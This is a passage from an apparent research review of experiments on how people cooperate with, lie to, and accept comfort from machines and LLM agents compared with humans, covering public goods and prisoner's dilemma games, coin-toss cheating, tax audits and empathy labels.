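Players used only 2% to 4% of their opportunities to punish, so any effect must have come mainly from the threat. Makovi and colleagues suggest that the threat stopped people from testing the machines. When only rewards were available, people who received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to give less in the next round, as if to see whether the rewards would keep coming. People with supposedly human partners kept their contributions steady. This difference disappeared when punishment was also possible. The researchers noticed the pattern only after looking at the data, and they describe their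 explanation as exploratory.

### One machine among several people

In most of the groups in that experiment, players believed that their partners were either all human or all machines. Makovi and colleagues told some other groups that only one or two of the other players were machines. These players contributed as much as those who thought all their partners were human.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, by Nico Mutzner, Taha Yasseri and Heiko Rauhut, examined this kind of mixed group more closely. The 236 participants played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three people and one bot. The researchers labelled the bot as human in some groups and as AI in others. Each round, every player received 100 tokens and afterwards saw the group's total contribution, but not what any other player had given.

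Under both labels, people gave about 40 to 50 tokens at first and 30 to 40 by the end. The average difference between the labels was 0.4 tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from about −4 to 3. The researchers counted any effect smaller than 5 tokens as negligible, and a formal equivalence test supported the claim that the true effect was that small. This is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference, since a small or noisy study can miss a real one.

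Caution is warranted partly because the researchers did not preregister the equivalence test or its 5-token margin. Their analysis also allowed for differences between individuals but not between groups, although the three people in a group saw the same totals and reacted to them. The interval is therefore probably too narrow. Finally, 44 participants (18.6%) said they had doubted the description of their group. When the researchers excluded them, the estimated advantage of the human label in the main model rose from 1 token to 3, which was still well within the range of chance.

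The label also had little opportunity to affect what people contributed, because it applied to one player in four and nobody could see what that player gave. The bot gave everything in every round in some groups and nothing in others, yet even this had no clear effect on contributions. Its label was therefore unlikely to have much effect.

Mutzner and colleagues suggest that pooled feedback hides the machine's behaviour and that a human majority weakens any reaction to it. The comparison of all-machine and all-human groups points towards the second explanation. In its first condition, players also saw only the group's total, yet they gave less when they thought all three partners were machines, so pooled feedback alone does not prevent the drop in giving.

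A human majority might matter partly because people still benefit from each contribution. With the pool multiplied by 1.5 and shared among four, each token contributed returns 0.375 tokens to every player. The giver loses 0.625 tokens, and the other three gain 1.125 in total. If one of the three is a machine, two thirds of that gain still goes to people, but if all three are machines, people may think that none of it does. Von Schenk and colleagues found that people are much less generous when they believe that nobody receives a machine's earnings. But neither group experiment varied who received the money, so this explanation is untested.

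### Talking before playing

Among humans, talking before a game is one of the most reliable ways to increase cooperation. Crandall and colleagues showed that a machine can also increase cooperation by talking. In their first experiment with people, players could not send messages. When people played with the machine, S++, both players cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds, and pairs of humans did not cooperate consistently either.

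The researchers then built a version called S#, which chose messages from a fixed list to match its current strategy. It proposed a plan, warned that it would punish deviations, and announced when it was punishing and when it had forgiven. It also considered its partner's proposals, but gave them less weight if the partner kept failing to follow them. In the final experiment, 66 volunteers played three different games with each other and with S#. Being able to send messages doubled the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, whether the pair was two humans or a human and S#.

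However, the computer interface hid the partner's identity. The experiment shows that a machine can persuade a partner to cooperate about as well as a person can, but it does not show whether it can do so when people know they are talking to a machine. Two experiments published in 2026 tested this with LLMs.

In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Zhen Wang and colleagues had 1,152 students in three Chinese cities play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner in every round. Each player sent two messages before choosing. Some students played with other students, and some played with agents based on GPT-4, each given one of three personas. Cooperative agents aimed for the best joint result, selfish agents looked only to their own earnings, and fair agents balanced the two while slightly favouring themselves. Half of the students knew whether their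 partners were humans or machines, and the other half were told they could be either.

Among the students who knew, only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as human partners. Cooperation was about half a standard deviation lower with the cooperative agents and almost a full one lower with the selfish agents. Students therefore cooperated less with the cooperative agents, which almost always cooperated, than with the fair agents, which usually did. Distrust does not seem to be the reason, since students rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy than human partners. This looks like the algorithm exploitation found in one-shot games. Although every partner was new, all of a student's machine partners had the same persona, so students paired with cooperative agents could learn during the ten rounds that these machines would cooperate whatever happened.

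But the machine label may not have caused the exploitation. Wang and colleagues found the same main results among students who were not told what their partners were. People might therefore exploit any partner that always cooperates, human or machine. The experiment could not test this because it had no human partners who always cooperated.

*Playing Against the Machine*, by Chowdhury Mohammad Sakib Anwar and Konstantinos Georgalos, studied longer relationships. At two British universities, 234 people each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After every round there was an 80% chance of another round with the same partner, so a game lasted five rounds on average and nobody knew which round would be the last. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other earned nothing.

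| Partner | Chat | Participants | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 54 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round of each game | 72 | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Human | Before every round | 54 | 76% |

All participants who played with GPT-5.2 knew it was an AI. A single chat raised cooperation with it by 35 percentage points, and further chats added almost nothing. With chat before every round, people cooperated 8 points more with the AI than other participants did with a human. That difference was borderline statistically significant and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. There was no sign of a machine penalty once the partners could talk.

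The experiment had no pairs of humans who played without chat, so its results do not show that talking removed a penalty. Anwar and Georgalos compare their results with an earlier experiment that used the same payoffs, in which people without chat cooperated with each other only 26% of the time. But in that experiment one in ten signals about a player's move was wrong, which makes cooperation harder to sustain.

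It also does not isolate the effect of believing that the partner is a machine. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of about 90% or more of its games and wrote long messages explaining its plans, while human messages had a median length of two words. People chatting with the AI also had 120 seconds per round, compared with 40 for human pairs, to allow for delays in its replies. A human who played and wrote as GPT-5.2 did might have drawn even more cooperation, as S++ did when it passed as human. The AI label may therefore have reduced cooperation, with GPT-5.2's good play masking the effect.

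### Breaking promises to machines

The Chinese students often agreed in the chat to cooperate and then defected, and they did this more often with each type of machine than with humans. By contrast, people kept their word to the text-only computer of 1996.

Wang and colleagues report these gaps using Cohen's *h*, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions. The values were 0.23 for fair agents, 0.47 for cooperative agents and 0.72 for selfish agents. If the rates were near 50%, the gaps would be about 11, 23 and 35 percentage points.

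The gap is largest for selfish agents, but these agents often broke their promises, so students may have defected to protect themselves. The cooperative agents always kept their promises, so breaking a promise to them is better evidence that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine, though again there was no equally reliable human partner for comparison.

People broke more promises to the fair agents than to humans, but they also reached agreements with the agents more often. These differences may have roughly cancelled out, leaving overall cooperation at the same level as with humans.

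Across all three personas, students cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke a promise. The coefficients of the fitted curve imply a peak at a little under one broken promise in five. This does not show that designers should make machines slightly unreliable, because the curve combines three kinds of agent that also differed in what they wrote and how they played. Wang and colleagues describe their findings as correlational, and they did not vary how often an otherwise identical agent broke its promises.

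Anwar and Georgalos seem to find the opposite, that participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate. But their figures combine messages from people and the AI, and the AI made most of the explicit commitments. Players could chat before every round, and the researchers identified 709 statements of a rule for playing the game, such as promising to cooperate for as long as the partner did. People made only 26 of these statements and followed the rule in 22 cases. That sample is far too small to show whether people keep promises to an AI as well as they keep promises to each other.

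### Why people exploited one cooperative machine but not another

Chinese students often defected against GPT-4 agents that always cooperated, while people in Britain cooperated steadily with GPT-5.2 once they had talked to it. The incentives were very different because the British participants usually met the same partner again, while the Chinese students met a new one in every round and so could not lose a partner's later cooperation by defecting.

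GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, but without chat it almost always retaliated when its partner defected, for 2.4 rounds on average. In about six cases out of ten, it kept defecting until the game ended.

The payoffs show how much this matters. Since each further round happens with probability 0.8, a player who always cooperates with a cooperative partner can expect

30 / (1 − 0.8) = 150 points.

Suppose instead that the player always defects. Against a partner that responds to the first defection by never cooperating again, the player earns 37 points once and 17 in every later round:

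37 + 0.8 × 17 / (1 − 0.8) = 105 points.

Against a partner that cooperates whatever happens, the player earns 37 points in every round:

37 / (1 − 0.8) = 185 points.

So defecting loses a player 45 points against the partner that retaliates and gains 35 against the one that never does. A selfish player would cooperate with the first and exploit the second, even in a repeated game. The British participants may therefore have cared no more about their machine partner than the Chinese students did. In Karpus and colleagues' one-shot games, too, Americans cooperated readily with an AI when doing so was in their own interest.

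Incentives cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 also retaliated in the games without chat, yet people cooperated only 49% of the time in those games. They may not have known how it would respond. Without chat, both sides cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and 52% in the last three, which is consistent with people gradually learning that defection left them worse off.

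They could have learned this from chat before they played. When the AI could talk only before the first round, about 95% of its opening messages contained a threat to punish defection, and 86% contained a promise to cooperate in return for cooperation. This would also explain why advising people to treat S++ like a human had so little effect, since the advice didn't include how the bot would respond to their choices.

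When players could chat before every round, nearly all the threats came from the AI. Only half of the threats that could be checked led to punishment after a partner defected, yet cooperation stayed at 85%. The threats alone may have been enough, or talking may have helped in some other way. For example, people may feel committed to a plan once they have agreed to it, even with a machine.

Conversation may also make people think more about what the machine intends. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (2019) reviews brain-imaging studies in which people playing against computers showed less activity in a region linked to inferring other people's thoughts. An LLM that discusses its plans might change that, but neither of the LLM experiments measured it.

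A further experiment could separate these explanations by giving some people the AI's rule in writing, without any conversation, and letting others chat with an AI that never mentions punishment. Asking people what they expect the AI to do would also help, which Anwar and Georgalos did not do but suggest as a next step.

Their estimates of people's strategies are weak evidence that people were more forgiving towards the AI. With chat before every round, the most common strategy against a human was to copy the partner's previous move, used by an estimated 40% of players. Against the AI, the most common strategy was to cooperate unconditionally, also at an estimated 40%. But a player who would retaliate and one who never would behave identically until somebody defects. Only about 16% of rounds with the AI came after a defection, so it is hard to distinguish these players from the data.

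Wang and colleagues explain the success of their fair agents differently. They suggest that people willingly give something up to cooperate with partners who do the same, but expect those partners to stop cooperating if others take advantage of them. The fair agents behaved most like this, so they may have seemed most like people. They present this as a hypothesis, and they did not ask students to predict their partners' moves.

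The two LLM experiments also used different models, countries, payoffs and instructions. Neither tested the same always-cooperative partner under both a human label and a machine label, so it is unclear how much people exploited the partner because they thought it was a machine and how much because it never retaliated.

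## Lying and cheating when a machine receives the report

Someone who breaks a promise to a machine in the prisoner's dilemma may be acting in self-defence, because the machine could defect too. Cheating tasks rule out that motive because the recipient has no move to make. The participant reports something that nobody else saw and is paid according to the report. In the simplest version nobody can catch a lie, so honesty depends on the participant's conscience and on how it feels to lie to that recipient.

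Lying to a machine is different from asking one to cheat for you. In experiments by Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025), which the Max Planck Society summarises in *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, over 80% of people cheated when they could delegate a task to an AI by setting it a goal.

### Measuring cheating without catching anyone

Researchers often ask participants to toss a coin in private and pay them for each win they report. No single report can prove that someone lied, since an honest person can win ten tosses in a row. But a fair coin wins half the time, so in a large group researchers can estimate how much lying there was from how far the share of reported wins exceeds 50%.

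Suppose people report all their real wins truthfully and also report a share *c* of their losses as wins. Half of all tosses are real wins, and a share *c* of the other half become false ones, so the reported win rate is

*p* = 0.5 + 0.5*c*, which means that *c* = 2*p* − 1.

A group that reports 60% wins has therefore misreported 20% of its losses. One person in five could have turned every loss into a win, or everybody could have changed one loss in five. Individual totals help to distinguish these cases. An honest person has about one chance in a thousand of winning all ten tosses, so if 7% of a group report ten wins, nearly all of those people lied.

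### Reporting to a person, a form or a recording

Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, used this task in two experiments with 848 people in all. The first involved 468 students in Zurich, 257 of them in late 2013 and the rest a year later. They tossed a coin ten times, typically at home, and earned 2 Swiss francs (about $2) for each win they reported. They wrote down the results, then reported "heads" or "tails" for each toss through one of four channels.

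| Recipient of the report | Year | Reported wins | Losses reported as wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, by voice call | 2013 | 53.5% | 7.0% |
| Person, by text chat | 2013 | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| Online form | 2013 | 62.0% | 24.0% |
| Person, by voice call | 2014 | 54.0% | 8.0% |
| Recorded voice | 2014 | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| Online form | 2014 | 61.3% | 22.6% |

Over both years, people misreported 23.4% of their losses on the form, about three times the 7.6% they misreported in a call to a person. It mattered little whether they spoke or typed to the person. People cheated almost as much with a recording of the experimenters' voices as with the form. Comparing the recording with the call is the best test of the effect of a live listener, because participants in both conditions heard the experimenters' voices and answered aloud.

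"Three times" is imprecise, because any error in the reported win rate doubles when it is converted into a cheating rate. The 95% confidence intervals for 2013 imply a cheating rate of 0% to 14% in the call and 16% to 32% on the form. The evidence that people cheated more on the form is stronger. Only six of 10,000 simulated experiments produced as large a difference by chance, and the difference appeared again with new participants a year later. That repetition is reassuring because the researchers registered the trial in July 2018, long after they had collected the data.

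This experiment also avoids a problem with games played for money, where people often assume that nobody receives the machine's earnings. In Zurich, the same researchers paid for every false win, whichever channel it was reported through, so beliefs about who would lose the money are unlikely to explain the difference. The experimenters also knew each participant's name and email address in every condition. The conditions differed in whether a person was listening when the participant lied.

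Maréchal and colleagues think that people cheat less when they report to a person because they do not want to look dishonest. If so, a human recipient should mainly deter reports that look suspicious, and it did. When the recipient was a person, 8.4% of participants reported winning eight or more tosses, compared with 20.9% when it was a machine and 5.5% expected by chance. But about 42% reported six or seven wins to either kind of recipient, compared with 32% expected by chance, so people still lied to the person when the lie was plausible.

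The researchers also asked 156 people online to imagine reporting to a person and to a recording. They expected to feel much less human presence with the recording and to care much less about the impression they made. They predicted 7.3 wins out of ten with the recording and 5.9 with the person. They were right that people would cheat more with the recording, but they greatly overestimated the cheating. Their answers are weaker evidence than the real reports because they only imagined the situation.

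Fear of punishment seems a less likely explanation. Risk-averse participants cheated about as much as the others, and the presence of a person did not affect them more. The instructions also ruled out follow-up questions. A live listener might still cough or hesitate at a tenth win, as Maréchal and colleagues acknowledge, but participants who dread that reaction are worried about how they look rather than about being punished.

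### Dishonest people choosing the machine

In the second experiment, 380 new participants reported ten tosses on an online form and then chose how they would report another ten some days later. About half chose to call the experimenter, and the rest chose the form. Each extra win in the first report raised the chance of choosing the form by about 4 percentage points, so someone who had claimed ten wins was about 19 points more likely to choose it than someone who had claimed five.

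Maréchal and colleagues suggest that firms could let customers choose between talking to a person and filling in a form, and concentrate audits on those who choose the form. This would be a crude test for fraud. Many people who had reported an ordinary number of wins also preferred the form, and some of the callers evidently cheated. Among the 88 people in the second round, those who had chosen to call reported 59.7% wins, which implies that they misreported 19% of their losses as wins, compared with 32% for those who had chosen the form.

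The callers' 19% is more than double the 8% among people whom the researchers had assigned to call in the first experiment. The sample was small, and some honest people may have dropped out because they expected to earn less. Even so, a human listener may not always keep lying as low as it was in the first experiment.

### Whether the recipient seems able to judge

In *Man vs. Machine* (2020), Biener and Waeber had participants report a private random draw to a chatbot or a person, and varied whether the recipient could demonstrate agency. People were least honest with a chatbot that could not demonstrate agency and most honest with a person who could. In *Would I lie to you?* (2024), Biener and Waeber found that signs of agency made people more honest with a human but not with a chatbot.

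Biener and Waeber also found that people were as honest on a standard online form as in a text chat with a person. In the Zurich experiment, people lied about twice as much on the form as in the chat. The two experiments used different tasks, and it is not clear which difference between them explains the conflicting results. But if Biener and Waeber's result holds up, removing the person does not always increase cheating, and a firm that replaces its claims form with a chatbot may get less honest answers.

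The evidence on human-like features is also mixed. *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found across four studies that customers behaved less ethically towards AI and robots than towards people, and that human-like features reduced the difference. The human voice on the Zurich recording had no such effect.

It may matter more whether a machine seems to be paying attention. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) cites experiments in which people cheated less in front of a robot or an on-screen avatar than when alone, provided it signalled that it was aware of the situation, even when it could not intervene. An LLM that remarks on an unlikely story might therefore discourage lying more than a recording does, but because these experiments compared the machine with being alone, they do not show that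 it would work as well as a person.

Researchers disagree about which feeling restrains people from cheating. Kim and colleagues think people expect to feel less guilt after cheating a machine. *No one is watching* (Espartel, Rohden and Araújo, 2026) reports a pilot study and three experiments on customers dealing with AI agents or human employees, in settings such as an airline. Customers were more willing to behave unethically towards the AI because they felt it could not judge them morally, and differences in the guilt they expected to feel did not explain the result. Prompting people to think about being evaluated did not restore the feeling of being judged when the agent was an AI.

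The difference was largest among people who cared little about being moral and thought that nobody would find out. But participants in these experiments only said what they would do and earned nothing by lying, so the results are weaker evidence about cheating than the coin tosses are. Feeling judged and expecting to feel guilty also tend to go together, so they are hard to separate with any questionnaire.

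### When the recipient can check the claim

Tax offices and insurers can check some of what people tell them. People might lie less if they think a machine doing the checking makes fewer mistakes than a human inspector. Protte and Mir Djawadi tested this with 170 students in Paderborn, Germany. Each student drew a card from an urn in private and reported its number, from 1 to 6. One randomly chosen student per session would be paid €15 times the reported number, subject to an audit by the experimenter or a computer. Without telling the students, the researchers had made 95 of the 100 cards twos, so they could identify nearly every lie.

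Both auditors followed the same rules. The chance of a check was 10% for each point reported, so a six had a 60% chance. A liar who was checked might still escape, but the chance of escaping fell as the lie grew. For someone who had drawn a two, the overall chance of punishment worked out at 10% for each point of exaggeration, and punishment cut the prize to €15. The average value of winning after claiming a six was therefore

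0.6 × €90 + 0.4 × €15 = €60.

Claiming a five was worth €57 on average, compared with €30 for telling the truth. Claiming a six instead of a five added only €3 on average and raised the chance of punishment from 30% to 40%, so a cautious cheat who knew the rules had good reason not to claim a six.

About half of the students knew the rules. The rest knew only that a human or a machine would decide whether to check the card and whether to reduce the payment.

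| Auditor and rules | Honest | Lied, but claimed less than six | Claimed a six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, known rules | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| Machine, known rules | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Human, hidden rules | 60% | 19% | 21% |
| Machine, hidden rules | 42% | 11% | 47% |

When the rules were hidden, students facing the machine auditor were more than twice as likely to claim a six as those facing the human. The type of auditor made almost no difference when students knew the rules. The share who lied at all did not differ significantly between the four groups, so the clearest effect was on the size of the lies.

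Protte and Mir Djawadi's main test compares only the people who lied, 17 with the human auditor and 22 with the machine, which is a weakness because the auditor may also have influenced who lied. When everyone is counted, 18 of 38 students claimed a six to the machine and 9 of 43 to the human. A gap this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. That is fairly strong evidence for such a small experiment, but each group with hidden rules had only two sessions, so the result needs repeating.

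Hidden rules may encourage extreme lies because people who do not know the odds have no particular reason to think a small lie is safer than a large one. But that would apply to both the human and the machine auditor. Perhaps students were also embarrassed to make the most brazen claim to the experimenter, as the Zurich participants seem to have been. Most students thought humans were more prone to error than machines, yet the machine auditor did not significantly reduce lying under either set of rules.

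### Tax games and tax software

People sometimes expect a machine to be worse than a person at catching lies. In an experiment by Ethan LaMothe and Donna Bobek (2020), 211 taxpayers were more willing to lie to tax software than to a human professional. They felt less of a social presence with the software and thought it was less likely to detect the lie. A review of the experiment, published in the online law journal Jotwell, gives the example of an accountant who asks a client about income missing from the official forms. A client with an extra $5,000 may worry that their voice will give them away, or may feel uncomfortable lying to someone they know.

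*Evading the algorithm* (Mutzner, Oberhauser and colleagues, 2023) varied only how a tax inspector was described. In each of 45 rounds, 300 online participants decided whether to under-report their taxes. If they under-reported, they gained 5 tokens when the inspector did not check and lost 10 when the inspector did. Participants believed they faced a human, a simple algorithm or a complex AI that imitated human decisions, but a program always played the inspector's moves, which were fixed in advance.

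| Supposed inspector | Evasion in rounds 1–15 | Rounds 16–30 | Rounds 31–45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Simple algorithm | 44% | 37% | 34% |
| Complex AI | 46% | 33% | 28% |

In the first 15 rounds, participants evaded tax considerably more often when they thought the inspector was a machine than when they thought it was human. They then met the other two supposed inspectors in turn. By the last 15 rounds, they evaded no more tax with the complex AI than with the human, but still somewhat more with the simple algorithm. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that people think a complex AI is more capable and so expect it to catch them more often. This explanation is incomplete, because people who met the complex AI first evaded as much as those who met the simple algorithm first. People may have needed experience with different inspectors before the description of the machine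 affected their behavior.

The gap was much smaller in *Does machine interaction encourage tax compliance?* (Murakami and Taguchi, 2022), a Japanese laboratory experiment where everyone had a list of recommended audit probabilities. Over 20 rounds, 38 students declared 78.1% of their income to human auditors and 40 others declared 76.1% to a computer. The difference was significant in regressions that adjusted for income, past audits and personal traits, but a two-point gap would matter little in practice. The human auditors could also depart from the list while the computer followed it, so the two groups differed in more than their beliefs about the auditor.

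These results fit those from Paderborn. People seem to treat human and machine auditors most alike when they know how likely a check is. Many tax offices keep their audit rules secret to stop people gaming them. Automating those audits may therefore lead some taxpayers to tell larger lies.

### Admitting embarrassing facts

A recipient that cannot judge people may also make it easier for them to tell the truth. People can earn money by lying about a coin toss, but the fear of looking dishonest holds them back. Someone who understates their drinking to a doctor does so to look better, not for money. If people care less about how they look to a machine, they should lie to it more for money and less to save face.

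Gale Lucas and colleagues (2014) tested the second half of this prediction in *It's Only a Computer*. Participants answered health-screening questions from an animated interviewer that they believed was either automated or controlled by a person. Those who thought it was automated were less afraid to disclose things about themselves and tried less hard to make a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. The experiment did not check the answers against medical records, so it shows greater openness but not necessarily greater accuracy.

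In later consumer experiments, people told more lies for material gain to an AI agent than to a person, but fewer lies meant to make themselves look good. The proposed explanation for the second result is that people saw less emotional ability in the AI.

Another experiment seems to contradict this. PsyPost, in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports that people wrote longer answers to a chatbot when researchers introduced it as human, and found it more comforting. But the questions concerned neutral personal topics such as work and goals, on which people have little to hide. Participants may have written more because they enjoyed the conversation or felt they should be polite, without revealing anything they would normally conceal. The experiment also had only 22 participants, and according to PsyPost the effect appeared even when people knew that the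 chatbot was not human, so it is weak evidence about the effects of sincere belief.

The same label can therefore have different effects on how much people say and on how willing they are to admit something shameful. A health service that wants patients to mention a drinking problem might do well to tell them truthfully that no person is listening. It would also have to tell them if a doctor will read the answers later, which could bring back the fear of being judged.

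Some lies both benefit the liar financially and avoid embarrassment, as when an applicant for health insurance hides a smoking habit and pays a lower premium. With a machine, the applicant would be less embarrassed to admit smoking, but also less afraid of seeming dishonest. None of these experiments measured which effect is stronger when both apply to the same answer.

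## Supportive messages labelled as human or AI

Someone who tells a machine about a drinking problem may want comfort as well as advice. Nearly a quarter of American adults have used AI for emotional support or mental health advice, according to surveys cited in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. Experiments on support test whether a supportive message helps people less if it seems to come from a machine. Participants in these experiments receive the message, whereas those in the games and cheating tasks decided how to treat a machine.

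Three questions about comforting messages are easy to confuse: whether machines write them better than people do, whether the same message comforts people less when it is labelled as AI, and whether people would go to a machine for comfort if they could have a person instead. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) concludes that readers find AI's wording more empathic than people's, that the AI label lowers those ratings, and that people still prefer empathy from a human.

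### Separating the writer from the label

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) varied who wrote a reply independently of who participants were told had written it. Participants recorded themselves describing a complicated situation in their lives. Either another participant or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, then wrote a reply, and the researchers kept the two kinds of reply to a similar length. Bing Chat typically restated the problem, said that the person's feelings were understandable and wished them well. Participants came back to read their reply, which the researchers labelled, truthfully or not, as coming from a person or from Bing Chat.

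*실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean statistics course, recalculated the results using data from 455 participants. Ratings ran from 1 to 7, and the score for "feeling heard" was the average of six ratings, including feeling understood, validated and cared for.

| Rating | Effect of AI writing the reply | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | +0.57 | −0.68 |
| Accuracy of the reply | +0.69 | −0.32 |
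| Responder understood me | +0.72 | −0.70 |
| Connection to the responder | +0.64 | −0.93 |

Replies written by AI made people feel more heard than replies written by humans, but believing that a reply came from AI made them feel less heard. The AI label lowered ratings by about the same amount whether a human or an AI had written the reply. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so people felt about as heard by an AI reply labelled as AI as by a human reply labelled as human. They felt most heard when an AI reply was labelled as human. Designers of support chatbots therefore face a temptation to present them as human, as do designers of cooperative bots, which also did best when people thought they were human.

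The label had the smallest effect on how accurate people found the reply and the largest on how connected they felt. The 95% confidence intervals for these two effects do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. People seem to have accepted that a machine had understood what they said, but felt less connected to it.

The human writers were untrained strangers. Outside raters found that the AI replies kept to emotional support, while the human replies offered more practical suggestions, and such suggestions may do less to make someone feel heard. USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard* reports that the AI label also made some recipients uneasy. The label's negative effect was smaller among people who already felt positive about AI.

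### The size of the label effect

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, examined the effect of the label in nine studies with 6,282 people. AI wrote all the replies, whether they were labelled as human or AI. In the first study, 725 people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds, believing that an AI or another participant was writing to them.

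The human label raised the reply's rated empathy by 0.34 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the human label would rate the reply as more empathic than a random person who saw the AI label about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the label's effect on feeling heard was 0.49, which corresponds to about 64%.

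Rubin and colleagues found the same pattern with longer and shorter replies, different delays and different LLMs. People also reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones after replies labelled as human. Zhao (2025), *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study with a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found an effect on empathy of 0.47. The analysis included only 272 people, too few to show that the effect has grown, but the result is good evidence that better models have not removed it.

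The label also matters for medical advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed people four short online conversations in which a patient asked about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux. ChatGPT drafted the answers and a physician edited them. Participants read that the answers came from a physician, an AI, or a physician working with an AI.

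The 1,050 people in the first study rated advice labelled as coming from a physician 0.27 standard deviations more empathetic and 0.28 more reliable than advice labelled as coming from an AI. The label made no difference to how easy they found the advice to understand. Advice labelled as coming from a physician working with an AI scored no better than advice labelled as coming from an AI alone, which is a concern for hospitals that hope a doctor's supervision will reassure patients.

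A second study, with 1,230 people representative of the British population, found the same pattern. People were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI had helped produce it. But when they could save a link to the service that had supposedly given the advice, similar shares did so for the AI (18.5%) and the physician (19.3%). Saving a link requires no commitment, and some people may have been curious about the AI, so this is weak evidence that the lower ratings would not affect behaviour.

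### AI compared with trained helpers

Untrained strangers set a low standard for comforting messages. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared GPT-4 with better writers. The human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten online writers in two of the four experiments, and from five volunteers at a Toronto crisis line in the other two. Altogether, 556 outside raters read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one human reply and one AI reply, and rated the compassion in both from 1 to 5.

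Without labels, AI replies scored 0.65 points higher than those of the selected writers and 0.83 points higher than those of the crisis volunteers. True labels reduced these leads to 0.27 and 0.38. When raters had to choose the better reply, they picked AI over the crisis volunteers 74% of the time without labels and 62% of the time with them.

AI's advantage in wording therefore seems real, at least for short written replies. But crisis volunteers train to help callers on the telephone, where they can ask questions and adjust their tone. In a supplementary comparison, their written replies did no better than those of the selected online writers. Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, suggests that an LLM avoids most of the clumsy remarks any one person might make because it draws on a huge number of human attempts at consolation. The Association for Psychological Science compares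 this to averaging many people's guesses at the weight of a cow.

The AI label halved AI's lead here but eliminated it in Yin and colleagues' experiment. Outside raters may care less about the label because they are judging how well someone wrote to a stranger, while the person with the problem also has to decide whether anyone cares about them. This would fit the fairly small label effect in the medical experiments, where participants also read other people's conversations, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

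### Choosing a person or an AI

Ratings of supportive messages do not show whom people would turn to for support. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose between a human and an AI. In the first three of their four studies, participants imagined a situation, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. They then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", and read and rated a reply that actually came from that source. In the fourth study, participants described six situations from their own lives and said whom they wanted to hear from. The researchers obtained replies to up to two of these situations, one from each source the participant had chosen.

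| Participants | Situations | Chose the human | AI's lead in rated empathy, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 online adults | Imagined | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 196 students | Imagined | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 195 students | Imagined, with better human replies | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 148 online adults | Their own | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The first study's rating also covers how comforted, validated and connected people felt. The human replies in the first and second studies came from five undergraduate research assistants. Those in the third study came from the crisis volunteers and selected writers in the earlier compassion experiments.

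People chose the human more often in every study, but they still picked the AI about four times in ten. In the second study, differences between people explained only about 1% of the variation in their choices, so few of those students can have had a firm preference. Some may have wanted to see what each deck contained. When the situations were participants' own, 48% chose a human most of the time, 26% chose the AI most of the time and 26% split their choices evenly.

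The combination of choices and ratings, which Wenger and colleagues call a paradox, may be less puzzling than it sounds, because people chose before reading the reply and rated it afterwards. They also rated only the replies they had asked for. If people tended to choose the AI for problems that a well-phrased message could help with, and a human for other problems, that would raise the AI's ratings. The researchers could have checked this by occasionally giving people a reply from the source they had not chosen.

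Choosing the human deck had no drawback. Rubin and colleagues introduced one by letting people choose between an immediate AI reply and a delayed human one. Many people chose to wait, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*. They expected a human to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and make them less lonely. Those who chose the AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious.

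### Why it matters who sent the message

People may prefer human support because they value a comforting message more if it took effort. Wenger and colleagues' results partly support this, since people felt more heard when they saw more effort in a reply. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort went with 1.09 more points of feeling heard for human replies and 0.72 for AI replies. But in all four studies, people thought the AI had put in more effort, by between 0.2 and 0.8 points. Perceived effort therefore cannot explain why they preferred humans, unless people answered the effort question by judging how long and careful the reply looked. They may also have credited effort to any reply they liked.

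There is better evidence that people doubt a machine's ability to share their feelings or care about them. Rubin and colleagues prompted the AI to write replies that emphasised understanding, shared feeling or concern. The label made almost no difference when the replies emphasised understanding, but it mattered for the other two kinds. The other experiments fit this account. The AI label did most harm to the sense of connection in Yin and colleagues' study, and it did not make medical advice seem less clear. In the robot experiments, too, people credited machines with more ability to plan than to feel.

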